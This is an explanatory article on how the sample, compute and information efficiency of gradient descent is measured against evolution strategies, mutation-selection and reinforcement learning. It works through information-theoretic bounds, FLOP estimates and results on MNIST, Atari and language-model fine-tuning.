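# How the sample and compute efficiency of gradient-based training is measured against other search processes

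## What is counted: samples, operations and bits

Sample efficiency measures how few examples, attempts or lifetimes a learning process needs to reach a given level of performance, and compute efficiency measures how little arithmetic it needs. Researchers apply both measures mostly to neural networks trained by gradient descent, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers a little at a time to reduce error. They also apply to biological evolution, learning from reward, and what a person learns between birth and adulthood. These are all search processes in a broad sense, because each tries candidates, or updates a single one, and keeps what scores better on some objective. Forecasts of AI progress often use ratios between the efficiencies of these processes ("a thousand times more efficient"), and people who disagree about such a ratio have often counted different things.

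### A hidden number

Someone picks a whole number from 1 to N, with every number equally likely, and a searcher has to find it. If the picker reveals the number, the searcher needs only one trial. If the picker only says whether each guess is right or wrong, the searcher can do no better than to try the numbers without repeating any, which takes about N/2 guesses on average, or about 500 when N = 1,000.

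Information theory explains the gap. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Singling out one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits, or 9.97 bits for N = 1,000. Revealing the number provides all 9.97 bits. A reply of "right" or "wrong" provides much less on average, because the searcher can nearly always predict it. The surprisal of an event with probability p is −log₂ p, so on the first guess "right" carries 9.97 bits and "wrong" carries 0.0014. Entropy is the average surprisal, weighted by probability: H = −Σ p log₂ p. For the first guess, it is 0.011 bits.

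A two-valued reply can carry more information than this if the searcher is more uncertain about what it will be. If the searcher can ask whether the number is above 500, then above 250 or 750, and so on, each reply halves the remaining candidates and carries very nearly a full bit, so about ten questions are enough. If N is 2, a reply of "wrong" identifies the other number, so right-or-wrong feedback is as informative as being told the answer.

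| Reply the searcher gets (N = 1,000) | Trials on average | Most the replies could carry | Absorbed by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number itself | 1 | 9.97 bits | 9.97 bits |
| "Above" or "not above" a midpoint | about 10 | about 10 bits | 9.97 bits |
| "Right" or "wrong" | about 500 | about 500 bits | 9.97 bits |

A small personal study, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, tested a neural network on this game, using ten random seeds per condition. Given the target, the network learned it in 2 episodes regardless of N. With right-or-wrong reward, it took 19 episodes for N = 10, 129 for N = 100 and 599 for N = 500. These counts are closer to N than to N/2, as expected, because the network keeps no list of eliminated candidates and a guesser who may repeat mistakes needs N tries on average. The study finds that the count grows as N to the power 0.89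 and interprets this as slightly better than random search, but the counts don't support that, since all three are above N. The low exponent probably reflects an overhead that matters more when N is small.

The study also tested a richer signal, a reward for getting close. This should have helped, but it performed very badly. Training took 7,004 episodes for N = 10 and did not succeed within 10,000 episodes for N = 100. The study attributes this to the network learning to collect partial credit for near misses instead of reaching the target. One toy set-up can't rule out bad tuning, but the result shows that a signal with more bits available can teach less.

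### How the search processes work

A neural network uses adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into an output, and a loss function measures the output's error as a single number. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each showing how much the loss would change if that parameter alone changed slightly. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then recomputes the slopes. Backpropagation makes this practical by running the network forward once, then applying the chain rule of calculus from the loss back through the layers. This backward pass computes all the slopes together, so a network with a billion parameters gets a billion slopes from one example.

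Random search and evolution use only the scores of candidates, so they need neither slopes nor information about how the scores are produced. Random search changes a candidate at random, scores the result and keeps it if the score went up. Evolution does something similar with a population, in which variants reproduce with mutations, sometimes mixing their parts, and the better-scoring ones leave more copies.

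In reinforcement learning, the learner acts and then receives a reward. Language models are usually trained this way with policy gradients. The model makes several complete attempts at a task, called rollouts, and training makes the choices in the well-rewarded ones more likely. Training backpropagates only through the model, to find how to make an attempt more likely, and the reward alone determines whether to do so. *Iterative RandOpt* classifies such methods by where the randomness enters. Policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO and GRPO sample different outputs from one model, while other methods sample randomly perturbed copies of the model's weights.

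### Samples and operations

Sample efficiency is the number of samples a process needs to get from a stated starting point to a stated target. A sample may be a token (a word or word fragment), an episode, a fitness evaluation or an organism's whole life, and even a single training run can be counted in more than one unit. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, distinguish training steps from tokens. Each step updates the parameters once, using a batch of B tokens, so S steps use B × S tokens. A run with very large batches reaches a given loss in close to the fewest possible steps, but it uses more tokens and more computation. A run with very small batches needs the least computation but takes more steps, so which run is more efficient depends on whether steps or computation is counted.

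Compute efficiency is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The standard estimate for training is 6 FLOP per parameter per token. In the forward pass, the network multiplies each weight matrix W by an input vector, which takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass does two such matrix multiplications, as Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) explains, one to find the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and one to find it with respect to the weights, which adds 4 FLOP per weight. Kaplan and colleagues write the total as C ≈ 6NBS, where N here is the number of parameters. Training a model of 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 8×10⁹ × 10¹² = 4.8×10²² FLOP.

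The rule leaves out some of the computation in transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. Each token in a transformer also draws on earlier tokens through an operation called attention, and the compute this takes depends on the length of the text. *CWM* (2025), a technical report on a code-generating model, derives an extra 6SdL FLOP per token, where S is here the length of the text in tokens, d the width of the model and L its number of layers. A standard transformer has about 12Ld² parameters in the count that Kaplan and colleagues use, so attention adds a fraction S/(12d) to the rule's estimate. For a width of 4,096, that fraction is 2% at 1,024 tokens, which is safe to ignore, but two thirds at 32,768 tokens.

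Generating text needs only the forward pass, for which *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) uses the same 2 FLOP per parameter per token. A rollout that the model generates and then trains on thus takes about 8 FLOP per parameter per token. For an 8-billion-parameter model and a rollout of 10,000 tokens, the total is 6.4×10¹⁴ FLOP, excluding attention. The same number of FLOP can take different amounts of time, because a model generates its tokens one after another and the hardware spends much of that time fetching weights from memory.

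A change to training can affect sample efficiency and compute efficiency differently. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models reach a given loss with fewer tokens but use more compute per token. For a fixed compute budget, they got the best results by training a large model and stopping well before convergence. Their advice on how much data to use has not held up. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) recounts how later work traced the error to misestimated scaling exponents and found that data and parameters should grow in equal proportion. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on, so training can skip computing gradients for the frozen weights. Thinking Machines found that on small and medium-sized datasets LoRA learned as much per step as full training with slightly more than two thirds of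 the FLOP, which makes it equally sample-efficient and nearly 50% more compute-efficient.

The third measure is information efficiency, in bits per sample or bits per FLOP. Bits per FLOP equal samples per FLOP times bits per sample, so a process can get few bits per FLOP either because each sample takes a lot of compute or because it carries little information. Both happen when the reward arrives only once, at the end of a long rollout.

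### Three quantities called bits

The trouble with bits is that the word covers three different quantities in this literature, and arguments slide from one to another.

One way to count bits is by capacity, the most information a signal could carry. A right-or-wrong score can carry at most one bit per attempt. In one of their mathematics experiments, Thinking Machines trained on about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so the scores could carry at most about 320,000 bits. They also show that this limit applies to policy gradients because each update multiplies a direction, which the model's own attempt determines, by a number derived from the reward. Only that number depends on what the task rewards, so the update can't hold more information about the task than the number does. It can easily hold less. If every attempt fails, the reward has zero entropy and the model learns nothing,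 however many attempts it makes.

Another quantity to count is the information the learner absorbs. In the hidden-number game, this can be computed with the KL divergence, which measures how far a distribution has moved: D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log₂ (Q(x)/P(x)), where P holds the searcher's probabilities before the feedback and Q those after it. With 1,000 possible numbers, a first wrong guess moves the distribution by 0.0014 bits, while certainty about the answer is 9.97 bits from the starting distribution. Researchers can't measure this directly in a real network, so they use bounds. For text, the total loss over a first pass through the data is an upper bound on the bits needed to memorise it, and Thinking Machines put this at around 1 bit per token. They also cite work in which networks stored up to 2 bits per parameter after long training. At these rates, ten trillion tokens contain some 10¹³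 bits, of which an 8-billion-parameter model can store about 1.6×10¹⁰, or roughly one in 600. The storage figure comes from synthetic datasets, so this ratio is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best.

The remaining quantity, bits, measures the result rather than the learner. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed ranking all possible outcomes by preference, finding the share that are at least as good as the one achieved, and defining optimisation power as minus log₂ of that share. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), the second-best outcome of eight is in the top quarter, which makes 2 bits. A result that random tries would match once in a million is worth 19.9 bits. If the outcomes are not equally likely, the share becomes a probability under a default distribution, the one that would hold if no search were going on. If every outcome worse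 than the one achieved is removed from this distribution, the KL divergence of what remains from the original equals the optimisation power.

Optimisation power is a badly incomplete measure of efficiency, though. A reader objected at the time that the formula leaves out the number of trials, so it can't distinguish a quick search from a slow one. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) adds that it measures how hard a solution is to find by chance, not how good the solution is, so one that is ten thousand bits harder to find may be only slightly better. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that choosing the right default distribution is most of the problem, since getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. Yudkowsky answered objections of this kind by saying that he had not set out to measure effort or impressiveness, which need a more complicated construction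 on top of this one. That seems right, so his bits should not be read as a measure of the effort a search takes.

An example in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power* shows how far samples, operations and bits can diverge. The task is to output ten million binary digits so that no two neighbours differ. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so producing one counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimisation power, although a few lines of code can do it. The example can be extended with a learner whose program already contains two routines, one that alternates digits and one that repeats them, and that starts with even odds on which of them the task rewards. A trainer scores 100 of the learner's outputs as right or wrong.

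The scores could carry 100 bits, but the learner gains only 1 bit, from the first score, because if one routine fails, the other must be the right one. Blind search would match the result with a probability of 2^−9,999,999. Nearly all of that improbability came from the routines, which were in place before the counting started.

Something similar happens in real training, though less starkly. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to improve a language model of about 7.6 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, while allowing only 13 numbers to change. Three passes over 7,500 problems with four attempts at each give 90,000 rewards, and so at most 90,000 bits. The 13 numbers occupy 26 bytes, or 208 bits, so the model could keep no more than that from training, plus the few bits that went into choosing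 the best of seven learning rates. It reached 91% accuracy. The ability to do arithmetic was clearly not in the 208 bits, so they must have redirected something the model could already do.

### What an efficiency ratio has to state

The size of the improvement depends on the model's baseline, which the paper reports inconsistently. Its text gives a baseline of 76% and so a gain of 15 percentage points from the 13 numbers. Its results table lists 76.0% for a smaller model and 88.2% for the same 7-billion-class model, which would make the gain 3.6 points.

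The starting point may also explain why reinforcement learning needs far more experience in some cases than in others. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) observes that programs which learned Atari games from scratch needed millions of hours of play, whereas a pretrained language model, which has already learned to predict a huge body of text, can improve markedly in as few as ten training steps. Its explanation, which it labels speculative, is that few bits are enough when the desired behaviour is close to what the model already does. Learning a language from nothing would require far more bits than rewards supply. If so, the sample efficiency of reinforcement learning depends so heavily on the starting point that a ratio which omits it has no definite meaning.

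"Ten steps" also makes training sound more sample-efficient than a count of episodes or tokens would. According to Thinking Machines, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions in every step. Ten such steps contain 5,120 attempts, or episodes. If each ran to 10,000 tokens, the total would be about 51 million tokens.

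A ratio should also make clear whether it counts total or marginal trials. Yudkowsky pointed out this distinction in the chess computer Deep Blue, which its programmers had to build only once but which had to search afresh in every game. If building a searcher takes F trials and each use takes m, then k uses take an average of F/k + m trials each. With F at a million and m at ten, the average is 1,000,010 trials for a single task and 11 over a million tasks. Both are correct counts of the trials the searcher needs. Comparisons of pretrained models with learners that start from nothing, or of a person with the evolutionary history behind that person, depend on whether the writer means total or marginal trials.

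The statement should also include the objective, because a process that aims at one thing may reach another only by accident. For the hidden number, a full statement would be that naming it with certainty, starting with no knowledge of it, takes about 500 guesses per new number for a searcher who gets right-or-wrong replies and one trial for a searcher who sees the answer, excluding the resources used to build either searcher. Changing any part of this statement can change the ratio.

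### Why the ratio moves with the target

Even with those choices settled, the efficiency ratio between two processes can depend on the target error. Suppose method A needs 1/e² samples to reach an error of e, and method B needs 10/e. To reach an error of 0.5, A takes 4 samples and B takes 20, so A is five times as efficient. At an error of 0.1, both need 100. At 0.01, A needs 10,000 and B needs 1,000, so B is ten times as efficient. Reporting a single multiplier for this pair therefore means choosing a target error, whether deliberately or not.

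Language-model training shows the same effect. Gundlach and colleagues define the compute-equivalent gain as a function f(C), where the new method needs only C/f(C) compute to match what the old one achieves with C. If each method's loss above its irreducible floor falls as a power of compute, f is constant when the exponents are equal and changes with scale when they differ. They compared transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that dominated language modelling before 2017. The transformer was 7.9 times as compute-efficient at a loss threshold of 3.4 and 29 times at the harder threshold of 2.5. Their curves give about 77 times at the compute budgets of 2017, but this is an extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters.

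This matters for a well-known estimate that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scales, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a factor of 100, and they attribute most of the difference to methods whose advantage grows with compute. But when they removed four post-2017 refinements from the transformer, the slope of the loss curve barely changed, so a single multiplier describes the benefit of those refinements across the whole range they tested.

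## Gradients against random perturbations on the same function

The simplest comparison uses two search methods to minimize the same loss from the same starting network. They differ only in how they compute the direction of each step. One uses backpropagation to compute the gradient, while the other estimates a direction by perturbing the parameters at random and measuring how the loss changes.

### What one evaluation returns

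Backpropagation computes the slope with respect to each of a network's d parameters, using about as much computation in total as three forward passes. The total stays near three forward passes however large d is, because the parameters share the backward pass's intermediate results, and this property is called the cheap gradient principle.

A forward pass through a perturbed copy of the network gives one number, its loss. Perturbing one parameter at a time can estimate the slope of the loss for each of the network's d parameters, but that takes d + 1 forward passes, or a billion and one for a network with a billion parameters. Reducing the loss may not require knowing every slope, and methods that perturb all the parameters at once rely on this.

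### From random directions to a gradient

Evolution strategies (ES) are the best-known methods of this kind. The version in Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, draws n random vectors ε₁ to εₙ, each with d independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1. It adds a small multiple σ of each vector to the parameters θ, scores the n perturbed networks with the objective F, and estimates the gradient as

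ĝ = (1/nσ) Σ F(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ

High-scoring perturbations pull the estimate towards themselves. The raw scores are a noisy guide, because a perturbation that changes nothing still contributes F(θ)εᵢ/σ. These contributions average out to zero, but each of them is very large when σ is small. Salimans and colleagues therefore score mirrored pairs, θ + σε and θ − σε, and the difference within a pair cancels the unwanted term:

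ĝ = (1/n) Σ [(F(θ + σεᵢ) − F(θ − σεᵢ)) / 2σ] εᵢ

This takes 2n evaluations for n directions. Now suppose that F is linear over such short distances, so that F(θ + σε) = F(θ) + σ g·ε, where g is the true gradient. The square bracket is then exactly g·εᵢ, and the estimate becomes

ĝ = (1/n) Σ (g·εᵢ) εᵢ

How well ĝ lines up with g depends on two averages. The component along the gradient is right on average: ĝ·g has mean |g|², because (g·ε)² does. But ĝ is much too long. A single term (g·ε)ε has squared length (g·ε)²|ε|², which averages about d|g|², since a random vector with d entries of variance 1 has a squared length near d. Nearly all of this length points in irrelevant directions. Averaging n independent terms divides the irrelevant part by n, so |ĝ|² is about |g|²(1 + d/n). The cosine of the angle between estimate and gradient is ĝ·g divided by the product of their lengths, which gives

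cos ≈ |g|² / (|g|²√(1 + d/n)) = √(n/(n + d))

A lemma in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) confirms the length of ĝ. For random vectors of fixed length √d, the mean of |ĝ|² is exactly (d + n − 1)/n times |g|².

With 30 directions and 1,000 parameters, the cosine between the estimate and the gradient is 0.17, an angle of about 80 degrees. With 30 directions and a billion parameters, the cosine is 0.00017, and the estimate is within a hundredth of a degree of perpendicular to the gradient. Reaching a cosine of 0.5 takes a third as many directions as parameters, which means 333 for the small network and 333 million for the large one.

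When n is much smaller than d, combining the same slopes in a different way would hardly improve on ES. The slopes along n random directions determine only the part of the gradient that lies in the space those directions span. That part typically has √(n/d) of the gradient's length, and ES already comes close to this limit. When n equals d, solving the linear equations would recover the gradient exactly, whereas averaging gives an estimate whose cosine with the gradient is 0.71.

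The linearity assumption is also harder to satisfy as networks grow. A perturbation has length σ√d, so a σ that is small enough for one network may move a larger one far from its starting point. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, prove that the ES update converges to the gradient for a broad class of objectives if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d.

### What a poor angle costs

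A direction with a small cosine still leads downhill if the step is short enough. To see the cost, suppose the loss has the same curvature ℓ in every direction. A step of size η against the estimate then changes the loss on average by

−η|g|² + ½η²ℓ|ĝ|²

The first term is the gain from moving downhill, and the second is the penalty for the step's length, including its sideways movement. With the best η, a step lowers the loss by cos² times as much as the best step along the true gradient. Since cos² = n/(n + d), ES needs (n + d)/n steps to match one gradient step. Each ES step takes 2n evaluations, so the total is 2(n + d) forward passes, compared with three for backpropagation. For a billion parameters, the gradient is therefore about 670 million times as compute-efficient as ES.

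Using more directions per step doesn't reduce the total number of evaluations, which stays above 2d. Each step is better, so fewer are needed, and this saves time if the evaluations run in parallel. In quick tests, Malladi and colleagues found that one direction per step was the most efficient.

Formal results agree with the rough calculation. *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) covers convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and have no misleading local dips, when each evaluation uses a random data sample. If a searcher can evaluate two points on the same sample, its error after k steps shrinks as √(d/k), compared with √(1/k) for a searcher that sees gradients, so it needs about d times as many steps to reach the same error. Duchi and colleagues also prove that no method using only such pairs can do better in the worst case, apart from constant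 factors and sometimes logarithmic ones. According to Salimans and colleagues, Nesterov and Spokoiny (2017) also found that the number of steps grows linearly with d for general non-smooth problems.

Without a second evaluation of each sample, a searcher can't take a difference, so the large unwanted term comes back. Duchi and colleagues mention one algorithm for this case whose guaranteed error grows with the sixteenth power of d.

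### When effective dimension replaces d

These bounds hold for the worst function in a class, and the networks people train may be much easier. Salimans and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model whose input features are all listed twice. Doubling the number of parameters lowers the cosine by a factor of about √2, but ES learns exactly as before once the noise and the learning rate are scaled to match. The extra error in the estimate is harmless because raising one weight and lowering its twin by the same amount doesn't change the output.

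The calculation above penalized sideways movement in every direction, but a loss may curve sharply in a few directions and be almost flat in the rest. The penalty for random movement depends on the sum of all the curvatures, which is the trace tr(H) of the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives. Malladi and colleagues define the effective rank r as this sum divided by the largest curvature. They prove that the slowdown per step is then proportional to r/n, with no dependence on d.

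If a function has a billion parameters, with a curvature of 1 in 100 directions and one millionth in all the others, the curvatures sum to about 1,100, and so r is also about 1,100. A search that tries one random direction per step then needs roughly a thousand steps to match one gradient step, compared with a billion in the worst case. Most of the 1,100 comes from the nearly flat directions, so r stays this small only if there are few sharp directions and the rest are very flat.

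The theorem needs the effective rank to stay low throughout a neighbourhood of the current parameters. The proof that the whole run converges at this rate also assumes that the gradient stays steep in proportion to the remaining error and that batch noise fades as the loss approaches its minimum. "Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes" expects low effective rank only when the model has, in effect, already trained on something close to the new objective. Its method, MeZO, evaluates one mirrored pair per step, and it worked only when each task was phrased as a text prompt resembling what the model had seen in pretraining. The paper does not measure the effective rank of a large language model, which would take too much computation, and relies on earlier measurements of other networks.

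The MeZO experiments support the idea that the slowdown is not a factor of d, the number of parameters. On a 13-billion-parameter model with 1,000 training examples per task, MeZO came within 1% of ordinary fine-tuning or beat it on 7 of 11 tasks. It took 20,000 steps of two forward passes each, while fine-tuning took 625 steps, each requiring about as much computation as three forward passes. With equal batch sizes, MeZO therefore used 21 times the computation, compared with about 9 billion times in the worst-case calculation. LoRA leaves far fewer parameters to train, but using it didn't make MeZO substantially faster.

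For a 30-billion-parameter model, MeZO used half as many GPU-hours as fine-tuning with backpropagation, because it doesn't have to store intermediate values. It needed more steps, but each ran 7.74 times as fast on an eighth of the GPUs. This advantage depends heavily on the implementation, according to the paper. The penalty for using random perturbations seems to stay small only when training starts from a pretrained model, since Sarkar and colleagues found that training a language model from scratch required large populations of perturbed copies.

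### ES against the true gradient on handwritten digits

*On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Zhang, Clune and Stanley, 2017) reports an early experiment on a network with 3,274,634 parameters, trained on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each gradient on a small random batch, here of 50 images. At every step, the researchers directly measured the angle between the ES estimate and the backpropagated gradient for the same batch.

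With 10,000 perturbed copies per step, the correlation averaged 3.9% and stayed stable during training. Reaching 20% took about 274,000 copies. The cosine formula gives 3.9% for 5,000 directions and 20.0% for 137,000, so it fits both measurements if the copies came in mirrored pairs. The paper doesn't mention pairs, but the agreement is hard to explain otherwise. The formula also accounts for the stability, because it depends only on n and d.

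After 2,000 steps from random initial weights, evolution strategies (ES) with 10,000 randomly perturbed copies of the network reached 96.99% accuracy, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) reached 98.69%. Each ES step used 10,000 forward passes per image, while each SGD step used the equivalent of three, so ES needed at least 3,300 times as much compute as SGD to reach 97%.

Training with larger populations took too much computation, so Zhang and colleagues approximated ES by adding random noise to the true gradient until its correlation with the true gradient matched that of ES. The approximation's learning curve was almost identical to that of real ES, including the small fluctuations. After 40,000 steps, the approximation reached 98.39% accuracy at a correlation of 4% and 98.99% at 20%, while SGD reached 99.11%. Real ES would need about 90,000 times as much computation per step to reach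 the 20% correlation at which the approximation nearly matched SGD.

It is surprising at first that ES does so well with such a poor direction. If the loss curved equally in all directions, a correlation of 4% would mean 625 times as many steps. Flat directions probably explain part of the difference. SGD's gradient is also far from perfect, since the gradients of two random batches correlate at only 39%. Comparing final accuracies also makes ES look better, because all the methods are close to their maximum accuracy after 40,000 steps and the comparison doesn't show how much sooner one of them got there.

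### Mutation and selection as noisy gradient descent

ES averages the results of many perturbations, so its resemblance to gradient descent is easy to see. The same connection holds for a much cruder search. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) analyses a search that makes a small random change to every parameter of a single network and keeps the changes only if the loss does not rise.

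On a locally linear loss, half of all mutations pass this test. Those that pass move downhill by σ√(2/π) on average, where σ is now the size of the mutation in each parameter. Averaged over all proposals, including rejected ones, the downhill movement is σ/√(2π). In all other directions the accepted mutations are random. As σ shrinks, the network's path approaches gradient descent with added noise, and averaging over many independent runs cancels the noise. Simulations with mutations of finite size showed the same correspondence. It also holds for a softer rule that sometimes accepts a worse network.

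This equivalence is in the average direction, and the noise determines how many evaluations are needed. After T proposals, the network has moved about Tσ/√(2π) downhill and about σ√(Td/2) sideways. The two distances are equal when T = πd. A network with a billion parameters therefore needs about three billion evaluations to move as far downhill as sideways, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.71 with the downhill direction. ES needs 2d evaluations to reach the same cosine, while backpropagation reaches a cosine of 1 with the compute of three evaluations.

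Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, prove a similar limit for a search that tries many mutants and keeps the best. As the number of mutants goes to infinity and the step size to zero, the chosen mutation converges to the SGD step. They also give a formula for the chance that a random direction lies within a given angle of the gradient. For 1,000 parameters and an angle of 60 degrees (a cosine of 0.5), the chance is about one in 10⁶⁴. The search would therefore need about 10⁶⁴ mutants, on average, to find one that close to the gradient, while ES achieves the same angle with 333 directions.

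Evolution strategies (ES) follow the gradient more closely than keeping only the best mutant does, because they use every mutant's score. In 1,000 dimensions, the best of a million random directions has a cosine of about 0.15 with the gradient, while averaging the same number of evaluations, taken in mirrored pairs, gives 0.999. In *NeuroEvoBench* (Lange, Tang and Tian, 2023), a benchmark of ten methods on nine network-training tasks, ES generally outperformed genetic algorithms, which breed from the best candidates. This is consistent with the calculation, but the benchmark did not isolate the cause. The equivalence proofs cover only the simplest mutation-and-selection loops, so they don't settle how efficient biological evolution is.

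### Functions without a usable gradient

Everything so far assumes that backpropagation can compute a slope and that the slope is worth following. Neither is true of a classifier's accuracy, for example. A tiny change in the parameters usually leaves every answer unchanged, so the slope is zero almost everywhere, and the accuracy jumps where an answer flips.

ES can still work in such cases because it follows the slope of a blurred objective, which is the average of F over randomly perturbed networks. If F jumps from 0 to 1 at some point, the blurred objective rises smoothly, with a slope of 0.4/σ at the jump. The slope is practically zero several σ away, so σ has to be large enough for the perturbations to reach an improvement but small enough to preserve the details that matter.

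Malladi and colleagues had MeZO maximise accuracy directly. On a sentiment task, accuracy reached 92.7%, compared with 93.3% when MeZO minimised the usual smooth loss. On a question-classification task, accuracy rose from a baseline of 32.0% to 68.6% when MeZO maximised accuracy and to 94.3% when it minimised the loss. A smooth substitute for the real target, where one exists, can therefore work much better, even for a method that doesn't need it.

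Chaotic objectives have misleading gradients. If each step of a simulation multiplies a small difference by 1.1, a thousand steps multiply it by about 10⁴¹. Backpropagation correctly computes the enormous slope that results, but that slope belongs to a wrinkle in the objective far too small to matter. Blurring the objective removes the wrinkle, and if F stays between −1 and 1, the blurred objective's slope can't exceed 0.8/σ in any direction. Lange and colleagues list long chains of computation and networks with non-differentiable parts among the problems for which gradient descent is inadequate.

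### Atari and simulated robots

In reinforcement learning, the learner can't backpropagate through its environment, so policy gradients have to estimate a direction from random trials, just as ES does. Salimans and colleagues point out that, when single actions correlate weakly with the reward, the noise in a simple policy gradient grows almost linearly with the number of actions in an episode, while the noise in ES doesn't depend on episode length. The gap between the two methods in reinforcement learning was much smaller than on MNIST.

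The Atari experiment compared evolution strategies (ES) with the published results of A3C, a policy-gradient method from 2016, on 51 games. ES trained on a billion frames per game and A3C on 320 million. Both used about the same amount of computation, because ES didn't use backpropagation or learn the additional estimate of future reward that A3C learns. ES scored better on 23 games and worse on 28. It ran for about an hour on 720 CPUs, while A3C took a day.

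The experiments on simulated robots compared ES with TRPO, a policy-gradient method from 2015, which was trained for five million time steps. The table shows the ratio of the time steps ES needed to those TRPO needed to reach each of three stages of TRPO's progress.

| Task | 25% of TRPO's progress | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Swimmer | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
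| Hopper | 0.53 | 3.64 | 6.94 |
| Walker2d | 0.41 | 5.69 | 7.88 |

On Walker2d, a two-legged walker, ES needed less than half as many samples as TRPO to reach the easiest target, but almost eight times as many to reach the hardest. The networks had over 4,000 parameters, so even the eightfold penalty is far smaller than the number of parameters alone would suggest.

ES trained a humanoid to walk in about 11 hours on one machine with 18 cores, and in 10 minutes on 1,440 cores. The job divided well among workers because they shared their random seeds in advance. Each could reconstruct all the others' perturbations, so it had to send only its score rather than a whole gradient, as a policy-gradient worker would. The faster run used more core-hours, though, about 240 against 198.

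## Evolution strategies against reinforcement learning on language models

ES and policy gradients performed fairly similarly on Atari games and simulated robots. Since 2025, researchers have compared them on language models, where both start from the same pretrained weights and receive the same reward. The usual policy-gradient methods here are PPO, which trains a second network to estimate the expected reward, and GRPO, which compares each response with other responses to the same prompt.

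### The Countdown experiment

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used ES to tune every parameter of models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each step used only 30 perturbed copies of the model. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target by doing arithmetic on given numbers. For example, it can make 17 from 49, 41 and 73 as 49 − (73 − 41). The table shows the results for Qwen-2.5-3B, an open model with about three billion parameters.

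| Training | Accuracy | Paper version that introduced the result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | September 2025 |
| PPO | 20.1% | September 2025 |
| GRPO, better of two group sizes | 32.5% | September 2025 |
| GRPO, run with the VERL library | 37.8% | February 2026 |
| Dr. GRPO, run with the VERL library | 43.8% | February 2026 |
| ES | 60.5% | September 2025 |

A sample in this experiment is one generated and scored response. In each of 500 iterations of evolution strategies, 30 copies of the model answered the same 200 training problems, for a total of 3 million responses. The run therefore used only 200 distinct problems and attempted each one 15,000 times. Reinforcement learning also stopped after 3 million responses. The accuracies come from 2,000 other problems.

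ES used the same settings for every model. For PPO and GRPO, Qiu and colleagues chose, for each model, the best of four combinations of two learning rates and two strengths of a penalty for drifting away from the original model. With only two values of each, every choice lies at the edge of the grid, and better values may lie outside it. Results in the current version of the paper suggest that the first baselines were weak. The new baselines use VERL, a widely used training library, and the best of them is Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops part of GRPO's normalisation. ES's lead on the 3-billion model shrank from 28 percentage points to 17. On the 0.5-billion model, ES and Dr. GRPO nearly tied, at 14.4% and 13.5%.

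The first version also claimed that ES was more sample-efficient than reinforcement learning and needed less than 20% as many evaluations. The current version omits both claims but still reports that, given equal numbers of responses, ES was more accurate throughout training on every model tested. In that sense, ES was more sample-efficient on Countdown. Calculating how many times more efficient it was would require the number of responses each method needed to reach the same accuracy, and the 17-point gap at the end of training doesn't provide that. If Dr. GRPO had levelled off below 60.5%, it would never reach that accuracy, and the ratio there would be infinite.

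### Mathematics and an outside test

Qiu and colleagues claim only that ES is competitive on mathematics. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with ES and compared it with published models that other groups had trained with PPO or GRPO. The comparison did not match the number of responses, and one of the published models was trained on different problems. Qiu and colleagues also selected the ES checkpoints partly for high scores on the test benchmarks. They describe this as standard practice, but it inflates the results of any method whose accuracy fluctuates during training.

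ES also raised accuracy on a small 4×4 version of Sudoku from about 2% to between 66% and 70% (the paper gives different figures in different places). This took 2,500 iterations, in each of which 32 copies of the model answered 800 puzzles each, for a total of 64 million responses. There was no reinforcement-learning run on the same puzzles, so the result shows that ES works on them but not how its efficiency compares with that of reinforcement learning.

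In *ESSAM*, another group (Sun, Dang and colleagues, 2026) criticised the Countdown set-up for using 200 training problems as a single fixed batch. They ran their own comparison on GSM8K, with a standard training set shuffled and split into small batches. Averaged over several models, plain ES reached 75.97%, PPO 77.72% and GRPO 78.34%. Plain ES therefore came last here after coming first on Countdown, although the gaps are small.

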